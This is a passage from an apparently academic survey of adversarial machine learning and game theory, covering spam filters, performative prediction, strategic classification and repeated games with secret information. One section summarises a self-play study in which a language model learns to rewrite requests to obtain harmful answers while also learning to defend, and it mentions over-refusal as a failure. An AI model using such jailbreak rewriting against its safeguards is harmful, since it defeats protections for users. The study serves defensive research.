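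The new filter did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unchanged mail. Like Dalvi and colleagues' second filter, it could treat mail that looked like undisguised spam as probably legitimate. That inference depends on an accurate forecast of the spammer's behaviour. The forecast was very good here because the spammer's actual gains, costs and taste for risk equalled the averages of the distributions that the filter assumed. For example, the spammer's cost of adding a word was 0.5, and the filter assumed a cost between 0.4 and 0.6.

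A second test made the spammer less predictable by shifting its beliefs about how likely the filter was to block each message. Naveiro and colleagues compared their risk analysis filter with a common-knowledge version, which treats the expected beliefs as exact. When the spammer's beliefs were close to the expected ones, the two performed similarly, unless the risk analysis filter allowed for too much uncertainty, which lowered its accuracy. When the beliefs were far off, the risk analysis filter did better. Its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. But the spammer still added no more than one word, and the filter's model included that limit, so the test doesn't cover kinds of disguise the operator hasn't thought of.

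Without such a limit, the method quickly becomes impractical. If a spammer could change any of the 54 words, each incoming message would have 2^54 possible originals, or about 18 quadrillion. If the spammer can add at most one word, a message that contains ten of the words has only 11 possible originals. Naveiro and colleagues also reduce the work by sampling the originals and running simulations in parallel. For demanding applications, the 2021 thesis *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* suggests moving the modelling of the attacker into the training phase. The original method also needs a classifier that gives the probability of each whole message, such as naive Bayes, which ignores how words occur together.

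### Common knowledge or a chain of guesses

Rios Insua and colleagues argue that common knowledge is unrealistic in security, where attackers try to hide what they want and what they can do. They don't think a Bayesian game solves the problem, because it replaces commonly known costs with a commonly known prior. In the insurer example, the customer has to foresee a weight of 0.428, which depends on the insurer's belief that c = 1 and c = 9 are equally likely. A customer with c = 9 who wrongly thinks the insurer is certain of c = 1 expects a weight of 0.489 and reports about 0.32 instead of 0.38. The insurer's weight is then no longer a best response to what its customers do.

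This objection is much weaker when the adversary sees the model first. A customer who can look up the weight doesn't need to know what the insurer believes. The insurer still needs a prior for c, but it would need one for risk analysis too. Under both approaches, the insurer then minimises its expected cost given how each type would respond, which leads to the weight of about 0.30.

When the players move at the same time, risk analysis faces an infinite regress. To forecast the spammer's choice, the operator has to estimate what the spammer believes about the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the operator expects, and so on. An equilibrium ends the regress by assuming that each player's expectations are correct. Rios Insua and colleagues instead follow it until the operator has no more information to add, then use a non-informative distribution, for example one that treats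 all possibilities as equally likely. In the spam test, Naveiro and colleagues stopped at the first level by assuming that the spammer's estimated probability of being blocked was scattered around the filter's estimated probability that the message was spam. This rule is convenient, but a spammer who reasons one level further could behave differently from the forecast.

The operator also has to choose a prior. Held-out mail was little help in estimating the sender's cost parameter, and it is unlikely to correct a bad prior either. The operator would have to rely on other knowledge, such as what spammers pay for botnets. Without such knowledge, a wide prior better reflects the operator's uncertainty, but in the Spambase test, too wide a prior lowered accuracy against a spammer who behaved as expected.

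### Compared with the worst case

A minimax strategy requires only a list of what the adversary might do, with no probabilities. In the earlier example, the strict filter was worth 2 against ordinary advertising and 1 against a saboteur who sends garbage, while the light filter was worth 4 and 0, so minimax selected the strict filter. If the probability of sabotage is p, the light filter has an expected value of 4(1 − p) and the strict filter 2 − p, so the light filter is better whenever p is below two thirds. An operator who puts p at 5% expects 3.8 from the light filter and 1.95 from the strict one.

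*Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (2025) proposes an equilibrium for games in which the players don't share a prior. Instead, a minimax-regret principle determines a separate prior for each player. Regret is how much more a player could have got by knowing the facts in advance. In the filter example, the light filter has a regret of 0 against advertising and 1 against sabotage, while the strict filter has a regret of 2 against advertising and 0 against sabotage. Choosing the light filter with a probability of two thirds limits the expected regret to two thirds in either case. The corresponding prior gives sabotage a probability of two thirds, at which both filters have the same expected value.

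This prior doesn't have to match anyone else's. An operator can calculate it without any data on spammers, so it isn't an estimate of how common sabotage is. An operator with good evidence that nearly all senders want to sell something would do better to use that evidence and choose the light filter every time.

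## Retraining and adapting round after round

An operator who can't estimate a sender's costs from old mail can instead release a filter, see how senders respond, and retrain on the new messages. The senders then adapt to the retrained filter, and the single-round game repeats. Suppose the senders are still myopic, so none of them accepts a loss now to mislead the operator later.

### Taking turns to respond

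In the simplest version, the players alternate, and each chooses a best response to the other's latest move. This can settle, cycle or diverge.

Alternating play settles in the one-email game. In that game the line search took the full step to the players' best responses every time, so alternating play follows the same path as the line search. The feature's distance from its equilibrium value falls from 0.197 to 0.034 and then to 0.007.

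Repeated retraining and adapting lead to a cycle in the game with two channels. If the operator inspects channel 1, the attacker switches to channel 2, the operator follows, the attacker switches back, and so on.

Play can also diverge when there is exactly one equilibrium. Suppose the learner picks *a* to minimize a²/2 + 2ab, and the adversary picks *b* to minimize b²/2 − 2ab. This game meets Rosen's condition for uniqueness, and its only equilibrium is (0, 0). But the best responses are a = −2b and b = 2a, so from a = 1 the players go to b = 2, a = −4, b = −8 and a = 16. Near an equilibrium, play settles if the product of the slopes of the two best responses is between −1 and 1, and here it is −4.

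Alternating best responses do converge in several classes of games, which Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues list in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022). The paper also describes no-regret learning, in which a player's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game learn this way, their average play approaches an equilibrium. In the channel game, the operator would inspect channel 1 about 40% of the time in the long run. But the players' round-by-round choices can keep cycling, as Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras showed in 2018 for a common family of no-regret methods.

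### Performative prediction

Retraining is common well beyond spam filtering, and the data often respond to a model without any adversary. A traffic forecast changes which roads people take. A bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such cases. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that results when the learner uses a model with parameters θ. The learner retrains by minimising its expected loss on the data that the previous model produced:

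θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the expected loss ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θₜ).

The theory doesn't require the learner to know why the data change or what an adversary wants. It needs only a limit on how strongly they react. D is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that earth piled in the shape of one distribution has to travel to take the shape of the other.

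Whether retraining converges also depends on the loss. Let γ be the smallest curvature of the loss in θ, and let β limit how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. Suppose two starting models are a distance Δ apart. Their data differ by at most εΔ, so the slopes of the expected loss differ by at most βεΔ. Since the curvature is at least γ, the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)Δ apart. If ε < γ/β, every round of retraining brings them closer together, and the process converges to a single model. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to that model to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

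Suppose the learner predicts the mean of some data, using half the squared error as its loss. The spread of the data is fixed, but their mean is 1 plus k times the learner's last prediction. Then γ and β are both 1 and the sensitivity is |k|, so the theorem guarantees convergence if k lies between −1 and 1. The table shows what happens when the first prediction is 0.

| k | Successive predictions | Outcome |
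|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Approaches 2 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Cycles |
| −1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | Diverges |

When k = −1.5, a prediction of 0.4 is exactly right, because 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Retraining moves the prediction away from 0.4 because each correction causes a larger change in the data.

A penalty on large predictions can stop this by adding curvature to the loss. With a penalty of θ²/2, the predictions for k = −1.5 become 0.5, 0.125, 0.406 and so on, converging to about 0.286. But the mean of the data is then about 0.571, so the learner's error settles at a constant value instead of growing.

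Perdomo and colleagues also show that their conditions can't be weakened in general. For example, let the outcome be 0 if the learner predicts ½ or more, and 1 if it predicts less. The outcome jumps at ½, so its sensitivity to the prediction has no finite bound. With a squared loss, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 and has a loss of 1 every round, while always predicting ½ would give a loss of only 0.25.

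One experiment simulated a bank that retrained a logistic regression model on credit records of 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but failed to settle when they reacted strongly. With the penalty and smoothness used in this test, the theorem guarantees convergence only for sensitivities below about 0.027, but retraining also settled at some higher sensitivities. When the bank instead took a single gradient step per round, the process still converged for the small sensitivities, although none of those tested met the corresponding condition for guaranteed convergence.

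The theory assumes that data depend only on the current model, so using the same model again always produces the same distribution. A spammer who keeps an old trick in reserve, or takes months to react, violates this assumption. The definition of a round also matters because only deploying a model changes the data, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. An operator can therefore improve a filter many times by adjusting its parameters in private before senders have anything new to respond to.

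### Stable models and optimal models

When retraining settles, it reaches a model that is the best for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it produces. In the mean example, the stable prediction is also optimal because it matches the mean exactly and the learner can't affect the spread.

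The two can differ, as in their example of a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The learner forecasts that the coin will land heads with probability ½ + θX, but the forecast affects the coin, so the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The loss is the squared error. Retraining leads to θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

When μ = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and X = 1, the stable model has θ ≈ 0.143 and forecasts heads with a probability of 64.3%, which is the true probability. The optimal model has θ = 0.25 and forecasts 75%, although the true probability is only 67.5%. Its expected loss is still lower, at 0.225 instead of 0.230, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Retraining can't reach the optimal model because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

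Stable and optimal models correspond to the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria of the single-round game. Suppose the data shift is the adversary's best response, b(θ), and that this response is unique for each θ. If θ\* is stable, it minimises the learner's cost given b(θ\*), and b(θ\*) minimises the adversary's cost given θ\*. Neither player gains by deviating alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. An optimal model minimises C_L(θ, b(θ)) over all θ, which is the Stackelberg leader's problem. In the one-email game, retraining therefore leads to the Nash weight of 0.346 rather than the best commitment, 0.290.

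Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is small if the data react weakly to the model, but it may be too loose to help if they react more strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss.

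A simple example shows the second problem. Suppose a firm can make up to one unit of a product that is worth more when more people have it. Making θ units costs θ²/2, and the price per unit is 0.75θ. If the firm starts at one unit and then repeatedly chooses the most profitable quantity at the last price, it makes 0.75 units, then about 0.56, and its output shrinks toward zero. But its actual profit at θ is 0.75θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.25θ², which is lowest at zero and highest at one unit.

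Something similar can happen to the lender who sets a credit-score threshold. Assume that there are the same number of applicants at every score, and that the lender always finds out who would have repaid. With a threshold just above 600, most people who score exactly at the threshold have inflated their scores and won't repay, so the lender raises it by a point. This repeats until the threshold reaches about 625, where half of the people at the threshold are creditworthy and the lender has no reason to raise it further. A threshold of about 650 would keep out everyone who won't repay, but the lender would find that out only by trying it, because the scores under a threshold of 625 don't show how applicants would respond to 650.

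According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction differs from models of strategic behaviour mainly in that it assumes the data change smoothly, while the other models start from what people want. A single applicant doesn't react smoothly, because a small rise in the threshold can make inflating the score no longer worthwhile. Across a large and varied population, though, a small rise changes the behaviour of only a few people, so the assumption can still be reasonable.

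### Adversarial training that never settles

Adversarial training also alternates between best responses, since it searches for the most harmful changes to the data and then fits the model to the changed data. Balcan and colleagues prove that this process may never converge, even with a linear classifier.

Their adversary can change each feature by at most ε. They call a feature non-robust if its mean in each class is no further than ε from zero, because the adversary can then push the mean to the other side of zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and ε = 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts the mean to −0.01 in the positive class and 0.01 in the negative class. The retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the means the other way, to 0.03 and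 −0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and all its equilibria have the same classifier. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the adversary shifts the feature by only 0.01, so that its mean is zero in both classes. The feature is then useless and the classifier ignores it. The adversary has no reason to deviate, since changes to an ignored feature have no effect. But an adversary that always makes the largest harmful change will never choose this smaller one. (Pinot and colleagues found no pure equilibrium because their adversary pays for its changes and leaves an example alone if changing it gains nothing.)

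Balcan and colleagues tested an alternative that puts the formula for the worst change directly into the learner's loss and minimises that loss. The learner then accounts for the adversary's reaction, as a Stackelberg leader does. They compared this method with ordinary adversarial training on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the true class 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak non-robust ones. Ordinary adversarial training classified 100% of unchanged examples correctly, but the adversary could fool it on every one. The alternative got 70% right with or without an attack.

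On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the alternative reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared with 20% for adversarial training. Training the classifier more thoroughly in each round made adversarial training worse. The two methods did about equally well with one gradient step per round, but one extra step lowered the accuracy of adversarial training by 10%, and two extra steps lowered it by almost 20%. A small step moves the classifier only part of the way to its best response, which limits the switching back and forth.

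The alternative needs a formula for the worst change, and neural networks don't have one. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also objects that game-theoretic work on adversarial training has covered only toy models. The proof therefore identifies one way adversarial training can fail, but doesn't show how often large networks fail that way.

### The slower player leads

In performative prediction, the data adjust fully to each model before the learner retrains. Real players adapt at different speeds. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that these speeds determine who leads.

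If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best way around it. The operator is then the leader, and should choose the filter with the spammers' response in mind. But suppose the operator retrains every few hours and spammers change their templates once a week. By the time a spammer counts the week's clicks, the filter has adapted to the new template. The spammer therefore does best to choose a template that works well after the filter has reacted, which makes the spammer the leader. Some ride-hailing drivers have used the same idea by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logging back on.

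A learner who updates slowly can find its best commitment without knowing the agents' costs. In the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, the learner slightly changes its model in a random direction, waits for the agents to adapt, and uses the resulting loss to decide which way to move. If its loss after the agents' response is a convex function of the model, then over T rounds its total excess loss compared with the best commitment is at most a constant times √d · T^(3/4), where d is the number of parameters. The bound on the average excess per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. A learner who updates quickly only has to retrain on current data, and if the agents learn well from experience, play approaches the equilibrium in which the agents lead.

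Leading isn't always an advantage. In one example from Zrnic and colleagues, the learner predicts an outcome with linear regression, and agents can shift a feature by up to B to raise their predictions. Suppose there is a single feature, with mean 0 and variance 1, that equals the outcome before any manipulation, and that B = 2.

| | Agents' shift | Learner's weight | Learner's loss | Gain in prediction |
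|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Agents lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both the learner and the agents do better when the agents lead. Agents who follow take the learner's weight on the feature as given and shift the feature as far as they can, so the learner has to make the weight small in advance. When agents lead, they shift the feature less because they know that a larger shift will make the learner reduce the weight.

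The example works only if the learner can't add a constant to its predictions. Since all agents shift by the same amount, a learner with a constant could subtract the shift and predict perfectly whichever side leads. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression when only agents in the negative class manipulate their features. Both sides then do at least as well, and sometimes strictly better, when the agents lead. But in the one-email game, both players have lower costs when the learner leads than when the sender does.

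The simulations confirm the theory, but they ran until the slower player had updated 50,000 times. At one update a week, that would take more than 950 years. An operator who wants to learn their best commitment from experience will need a faster method or some prior knowledge of the senders.

### Learning from one response at a time

An operator can also learn from single messages instead of waiting for a whole population to adapt. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), Dong, Roth and colleagues consider a learner who publishes a new linear classifier in every round. One sender sees the classifier and submits a message, which spammers first change in the way that suits them best. The learner sees the submitted version and, afterwards, its true class, but never the original message or the cost of changing it, both of which can vary by sender.

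Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret:

R = Σₜ ℓ(wₜ, response to wₜ) − min over w of Σₜ ℓ(w, response to w).

The first sum is the learner's actual loss. The second is the loss that the best fixed classifier in hindsight would have had, with the same senders responding to it. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed classifier or falls below it.

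They look for conditions that make the learner's problem convex. For example, if a spammer's loss is the score and changing the message costs ρ/2 times the squared distance, the spammer sends x − w/ρ, which scores w · x − ‖w‖²/ρ. The learner's logistic loss on that message is

log(1 + e^(‖w‖²/ρ − w · x)),

which is convex in w. Their general condition covers many other costs, including other powers of a distance greater than one. The assumption that only spammers change their messages is important. If legitimate senders made the same change, the squared term would have the opposite sign in the loss on their messages, and that loss generally wouldn't be convex.

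The learner can calculate how its loss on a legitimate message would have changed with slightly different weights, but it can't do this for spam because it doesn't know how the spammer would have responded. The bound on its regret over T rounds therefore depends on the proportion of spammers, ranging from a rate of √T when nobody is strategic to T^(3/4) when everybody is. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, those rates give 100 and 1,000.

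Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, count mistakes instead of using smooth costs. Their senders care only about the current round and can move a message's features by at most a distance δ. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner can't in general have both low Stackelberg regret and low external regret, the standard measure, which compares classifiers on the messages the learner actually received. In their example, the learner has two classifiers, h and h′.

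| | Senders respond to h | Senders respond to h′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors of h** | 20% | 90% |
| **Errors of h′** | 5% | 25% |

A learner who uses h sees that h′ would have made far fewer errors on the messages it received. But if it switches, the senders adapt and the error rate rises to 25%. On these new messages, h would have been wrong 90% of the time, so the learner has no apparent reason to switch back. In performative prediction terms, h′ is stable and h is optimal. After 10,000 rounds, the learner with h′ has made about 500 more mistakes than it would have with h, even though its external regret is low.

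Their own algorithm, Grinder, works out what would have happened with other classifiers. If a sender submits a message r, the original lies within δ of r, so any other version that the sender could have submitted lies within 2δ of r. A classifier that gives the same label to every point within 2δ would have given that label whatever the sender did. The algorithm can therefore calculate the loss of many classifiers that it didn't use. It divides the set of possible classifiers into pieces according to this information and chooses among them at random, favouring those with low estimated losses. Its regret is at most of the order of

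√(T · log(TV/v) · log(V/v)),

where V is the volume of the whole set and v that of the smallest piece. If v doesn't become too small, this is close to √T, and Chen and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound.

Regret can stop growing if the learner starts with enough knowledge. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025), the learner has a set of hypotheses about the followers it will meet. Its total regret is at most a number called the SL dimension, which falls each round by at least as much as the learner loses. This number is no larger than the Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how hard a set of hypotheses is to learn online. If the learner loses at most 1 per round and has a million hypotheses, its total regret is therefore at most about 20, however many rounds follow. For a spam filter, it would be difficult to include the right hypothesis in the set. *On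 Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies learners who randomise.

### Choosing among several classifiers

Retraining a large neural network after every attack takes a lot of computation. Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), in *Playing to Learn Better*, instead train several classifiers in advance and let the learner choose among them. They tested this on classifiers that label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The adversary either left a review alone or replaced one, two or three of its most influential characters. The first classifier had trained only on clean reviews, and the other two had further training on reviews with one or two replacements.

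The learner doesn't know how often each kind of attack occurs. It plays a repeated Bayesian game against a simulated adversary, looking up to 20 moves ahead, and updates its estimate of the attack mix after each trial. The estimate came within 5% of the true mix after about six trials. The table compares the accuracy of one version of this method with that of the most heavily trained classifier.

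| Reviews | Chosen by the game | Most heavily trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| One replacement | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Two replacements | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| Three replacements | 72.2% | 75.0% |

The single classifier was more accurate in every row. The game's benefit comes from sometimes using classifiers that need fewer resources to run, so it depends on how many resources the more heavily trained ones need. The test also used a fixed mix of attacks. An adversary who noticed which classifiers the learner favoured could change the mix, which would make the estimate out of date.

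### Training the attacker too

Defences generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks. One response is to train the attacker alongside the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains one language model to play both roles in turn. As the attacker, the model rewrites requests to get a harmful answer, and as the defender, it has to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It learns both roles by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and an improvement in one role changes what it needs to learn in the other.

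The researchers compared this with training for only one of the roles. When only the defender learned, it soon became almost perfectly harmless against the attacks used in training and initially appeared to do better than the model trained in both roles. But it had overfitted to those attacks and did poorly on other tests. When only the attacker learned, it kept succeeding against the fixed defender, but partly by changing what was asked, since only about 60% of its rewritten requests stayed faithful to the originals. The model trained in both roles started out worse as a defender, then improved steadily as its attacks succeeded less often, and ended up more robust.

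A defender can also protect itself by refusing too much, as a spam filter could by blocking all mail. The remedy in this study was to let the models reason in hidden text before answering. Without that step, one version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had a compliance score of 0.528 because it refused so many harmless requests. With hidden reasoning, its score rose to 0.936 and it remained safe. The effect varied between model families, and one scored 0.948 without hidden reasoning.

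## Players who plan across rounds

A myopic sender floods a lenient filter because flooding brings the largest gain in the current round. A sender who also cares about later rounds must consider how the operator will react. It may hold back to keep the filter lenient, save a trick that still works for later, or accept a loss now to mislead an operator who learns from its behaviour.

### When everyone knows the last round

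Suppose the operator and the bulk sender play their one-round game ten times, and both know that the tenth round is the last. In round ten, their choices can't affect any later round, so the operator is strict and the sender floods, whatever happened before. In round nine, both know that nothing they do will change round ten, so they play strict/flood there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player gets a total of 10, although ten rounds of lenient/restrained would have given each 30.

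The argument needs complete information, a last round that both players know, and a stage game with only one equilibrium. A prediction game that meets the uniqueness conditions of Brückner and colleagues has only one equilibrium, so planning ahead doesn't change the outcome of a series with a known end if the costs stay the same from round to round.

If the stage game has several equilibria, threats can work even in a short series. The newsletter game has one equilibrium where the players settle on a formatting convention, with a loss of 0.425 each, and another where they ignore the feature, with a loss of 0.693 each. The players can therefore plan to settle on a convention in the last round if everyone has followed the plan until then, and to ignore the feature otherwise. Deviating earlier increases a player's last-round loss by 0.268, which deters any deviation that gains less than that.

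### Threats when nobody knows the end

Operators and spammers seldom know which round will be their last. Game theorists model this uncertainty with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. The factor can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be no next round, or both.

Suppose both players play lenient/restrained until someone deviates, and strict/flood forever after that. The table shows what each player gets by following this plan or deviating from it.

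| | Payoff per round if both follow the plan | Payoff in the round of deviating | Payoff in each later round | Smallest δ that deters deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Sender | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |

A sender who follows the plan gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A sender who floods gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Following the plan is at least as good if

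3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ ≥ 1/2.

For the operator, the condition is 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, so δ ≥ 1/3. The sender needs more patience because it gains 2 by deviating, while the operator gains only 1. If both have a discount factor of at least 1/2, neither has a reason to deviate, and they reach the outcome they could not reach in a single round. The threat is credible because strict/flood is an equilibrium of the stage game, so neither player gains by ending the punishment alone.

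Repetition can also replace a binding commitment. In the one-email game, both players do better when the learner commits to its best weight, 0.290, than at the Nash equilibrium. But once the sender has responded, the learner would want to switch to about 0.357. In a repeated game, the sender can threaten to play the Nash equilibrium forever after such a switch. Switching lowers the learner's loss by about 0.0026 once, then raises it by about 0.0026 in every later round, so a discount factor slightly above one half is enough to keep the weight at 0.290.

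These plans assume that each player sees what the other did. An operator who notices a flood may not know which of thousands of senders caused it, and a strict filter punishes all of them. A single small sender might reasonably expect its own flood to go unnoticed. The model omits this problem because it merges all senders into one player.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem generalises the example. Game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it, hence the name. It uses two definitions:

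- A pair of average payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the cells of the stage game.
- A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it when it responds as well as it can.

The folk theorem states that if a feasible pair of payoffs gives each player more than its minimax payoff, then some equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair whenever the players are patient enough. The standard version assumes that players repeat the same stage game with no known end, have complete information, and observe all earlier moves. With three or more players, making every punishment credible can require a further condition.

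In the operator's game, each player's minimax payoff is 1. The operator can guarantee itself at least 1 by being strict, and the sender can keep it from getting more by flooding. Likewise, the sender can guarantee itself at least 1 by flooding, and the operator can keep it from getting more by being strict. The theorem therefore covers lenient/restrained in every round, as well as much less balanced arrangements. If the sender floods a lenient filter every second round and shows restraint in between, the operator averages 1.5 and the sender 4. A patient operator could accept this in equilibrium, because deviating would lead to an average of 1.

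Repeating the single-round equilibrium is always an equilibrium of the repeated game, but with patient players it is usually one of many. An operator therefore can't use a uniqueness theorem for a single round to predict which equilibrium will arise over many rounds. The players again need some way to coordinate, and the cost functions alone don't provide one.

Zero-sum games with complete information are an exception. In the game with two channels, the value stays at 0.36 per round however far ahead the players plan, because each player can guarantee it by drawing independently from its equilibrium probabilities every round. Threats don't help because no outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium.

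### When repeated games are easier to solve

Players in a single-round game also can't threaten to punish each other later, and such threats can make an equilibrium easy to find. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an efficient method for finding one when two players care about their average payoff over an endless series of rounds, but no such method is known for a single round.

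Their algorithm uses the folk theorem. It finds each player's minimax payoff by solving a zero-sum game, which is easy. If some mixture of cells gives both players more than their minimax payoffs, they can cycle through those cells in the right proportions and punish anyone who leaves the cycle. Each player only has to remember the current position in the cycle and whether a punishment is under way. In a single round, players can't threaten future punishment, so each choice has to be a best response to the other.

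*A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (De Cote and Littman, 2008) extended the approach to two players who repeatedly play a game with changing states, and computed approximate equilibria. Its method searches the possible agreements for the one that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their guaranteed payoffs. In the operator's game, this selects lenient/restrained, where each player gains 2.

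With a third player, repetition no longer makes equilibria easier to find. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with k + 1 players is as hard as finding one of a single-round game with k players. Finding one for a repeated three-player game is therefore intractable under standard assumptions, even if every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. In the 2010 journal version, they turn any two-player game into a three-player game whose equilibria correspond to those of the original single-round game, even when the new game is repeated.

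Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2019), in *The truth behind the myth of the Folk theorem*, get around this result by modeling players as efficient computer programs with memory and assuming that public-key encryption is secure. Approximate equilibria can then be computed efficiently for any fixed number of players. Encryption helps because two players can coordinate a punishment that a third player can't predict.

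The two-player results apply to spam filtering only if we treat all senders as one player and all operators as another. They also give running time as a function of the payoff table's size, which is enormous if the table has a row for every possible classifier.

### A secret loses its value through use

Repeating a zero-sum game doesn't change its value if the players have complete information, but it can if one player knows something the other doesn't. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced repeated games of this second kind in the 1960s. One of the basic questions about them is how much of its information a player should use (Renault, 2018).

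Their best-known example can be retold with an attacker and an operator. The attacker has two tricks, of which only one works against the operator's system. The attacker knows which one. The operator considers both equally likely and can watch for only one trick at a time. These are the attacker's payoffs:

```
Only trick 1 works:  | 1  0 |      Only trick 2 works:  | 0  0 |
                     | 0  0 |                           | 0  1 |
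```

The rows are the attacker's choices, trying trick 1 or trick 2, and the columns are the operator's, watching for trick 2 or trick 1. The attacker gains 1 if it tries the trick that works while the operator watches for the other. The operator later sees which trick the attacker tried, but not whether it succeeded.

In a single round, the attacker uses the trick that works. The operator can only guess, so the attacker succeeds with probability 1/2.

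If the attacker does the same in a long series, the operator learns from the first attempt which trick works. From then on, the operator watches for that trick and the attacker gets nothing, so its average payoff approaches zero. The attacker does better by acting as if it didn't know which trick worked. If it picks a trick at random in every round, the trick works half the time, and half the time the operator is watching for the other trick, so the attacker averages 1/4. No strategy gives it more than this in the long run.

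The general result uses the value of the game when neither player knows the state. If trick 1 is the one that works with probability *p*, that value is

u(p) = p(1 − p).

The attacker's behaviour can shift the operator's belief away from ½, but the possible resulting beliefs must average ½. For example, an attacker who slightly favours the working trick might lead the operator to a belief of 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. The value is 0.16 at either belief, less than the 0.25 at ½. Because u curves downwards, any such shift lowers the attacker's long-run payoff.

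Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value is always the concavification of u, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below u. *"Cav u" and the Dual Game* gives a later proof. If u is already concave, as here, the informed player should reveal nothing. Other games reward full disclosure, and in some it pays to reveal part of the secret. Another of their examples has these payoffs for the informed player, who chooses the row:

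```
State a:  | 4  0   2 |      State b:  | 0  4  -2 |
          | 4  0  -2 |                | 0  4   2 |
```

If the states are equally likely and the informed player reveals nothing, the opponent chooses the third column, and the informed player's average payoff is 0. If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent chooses the second column in state a and the first in state b, and the payoff is again 0. The informed player can do better by choosing a row at random once and playing it forever. In state a, it chooses the top row with probability 3/4 and the bottom row with probability 1/4, and in state b it reverses these probabilities. An opponent who sees the top row then believes in state a with probability 3/4. The three columns give the informed player 3, 1 and 1 on average, so it averages at least 1 per round.

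If the last round is known, the attacker can hide its knowledge until then and use the trick that works, which raises its average over n rounds to at least 1/4 + 1/(4n). An impatient attacker may prefer to use its knowledge in the first round. This is worth ½(1 − δ) per round in discounted terms, which is more than the 1/4 from hiding it if δ is below 1/2.

Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, shows that the result still holds if a succession of short-lived players replaces the uninformed player, provided each one sees all earlier moves. An attacker with a secret therefore does no better in the long run against a myopic operator with good records than against a single long-lived opponent. If the records are imperfect, the attacker can sometimes do better.

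*A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that the game may have no value if the informed player is unsure what its opponent believes. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) study payoffs, such as long-run averages, that stay the same when the players change their moves in any finite number of rounds. The informed player can still guarantee the concavification and no more, but the uninformed player may be unable to keep the informed player's payoff down to that amount.

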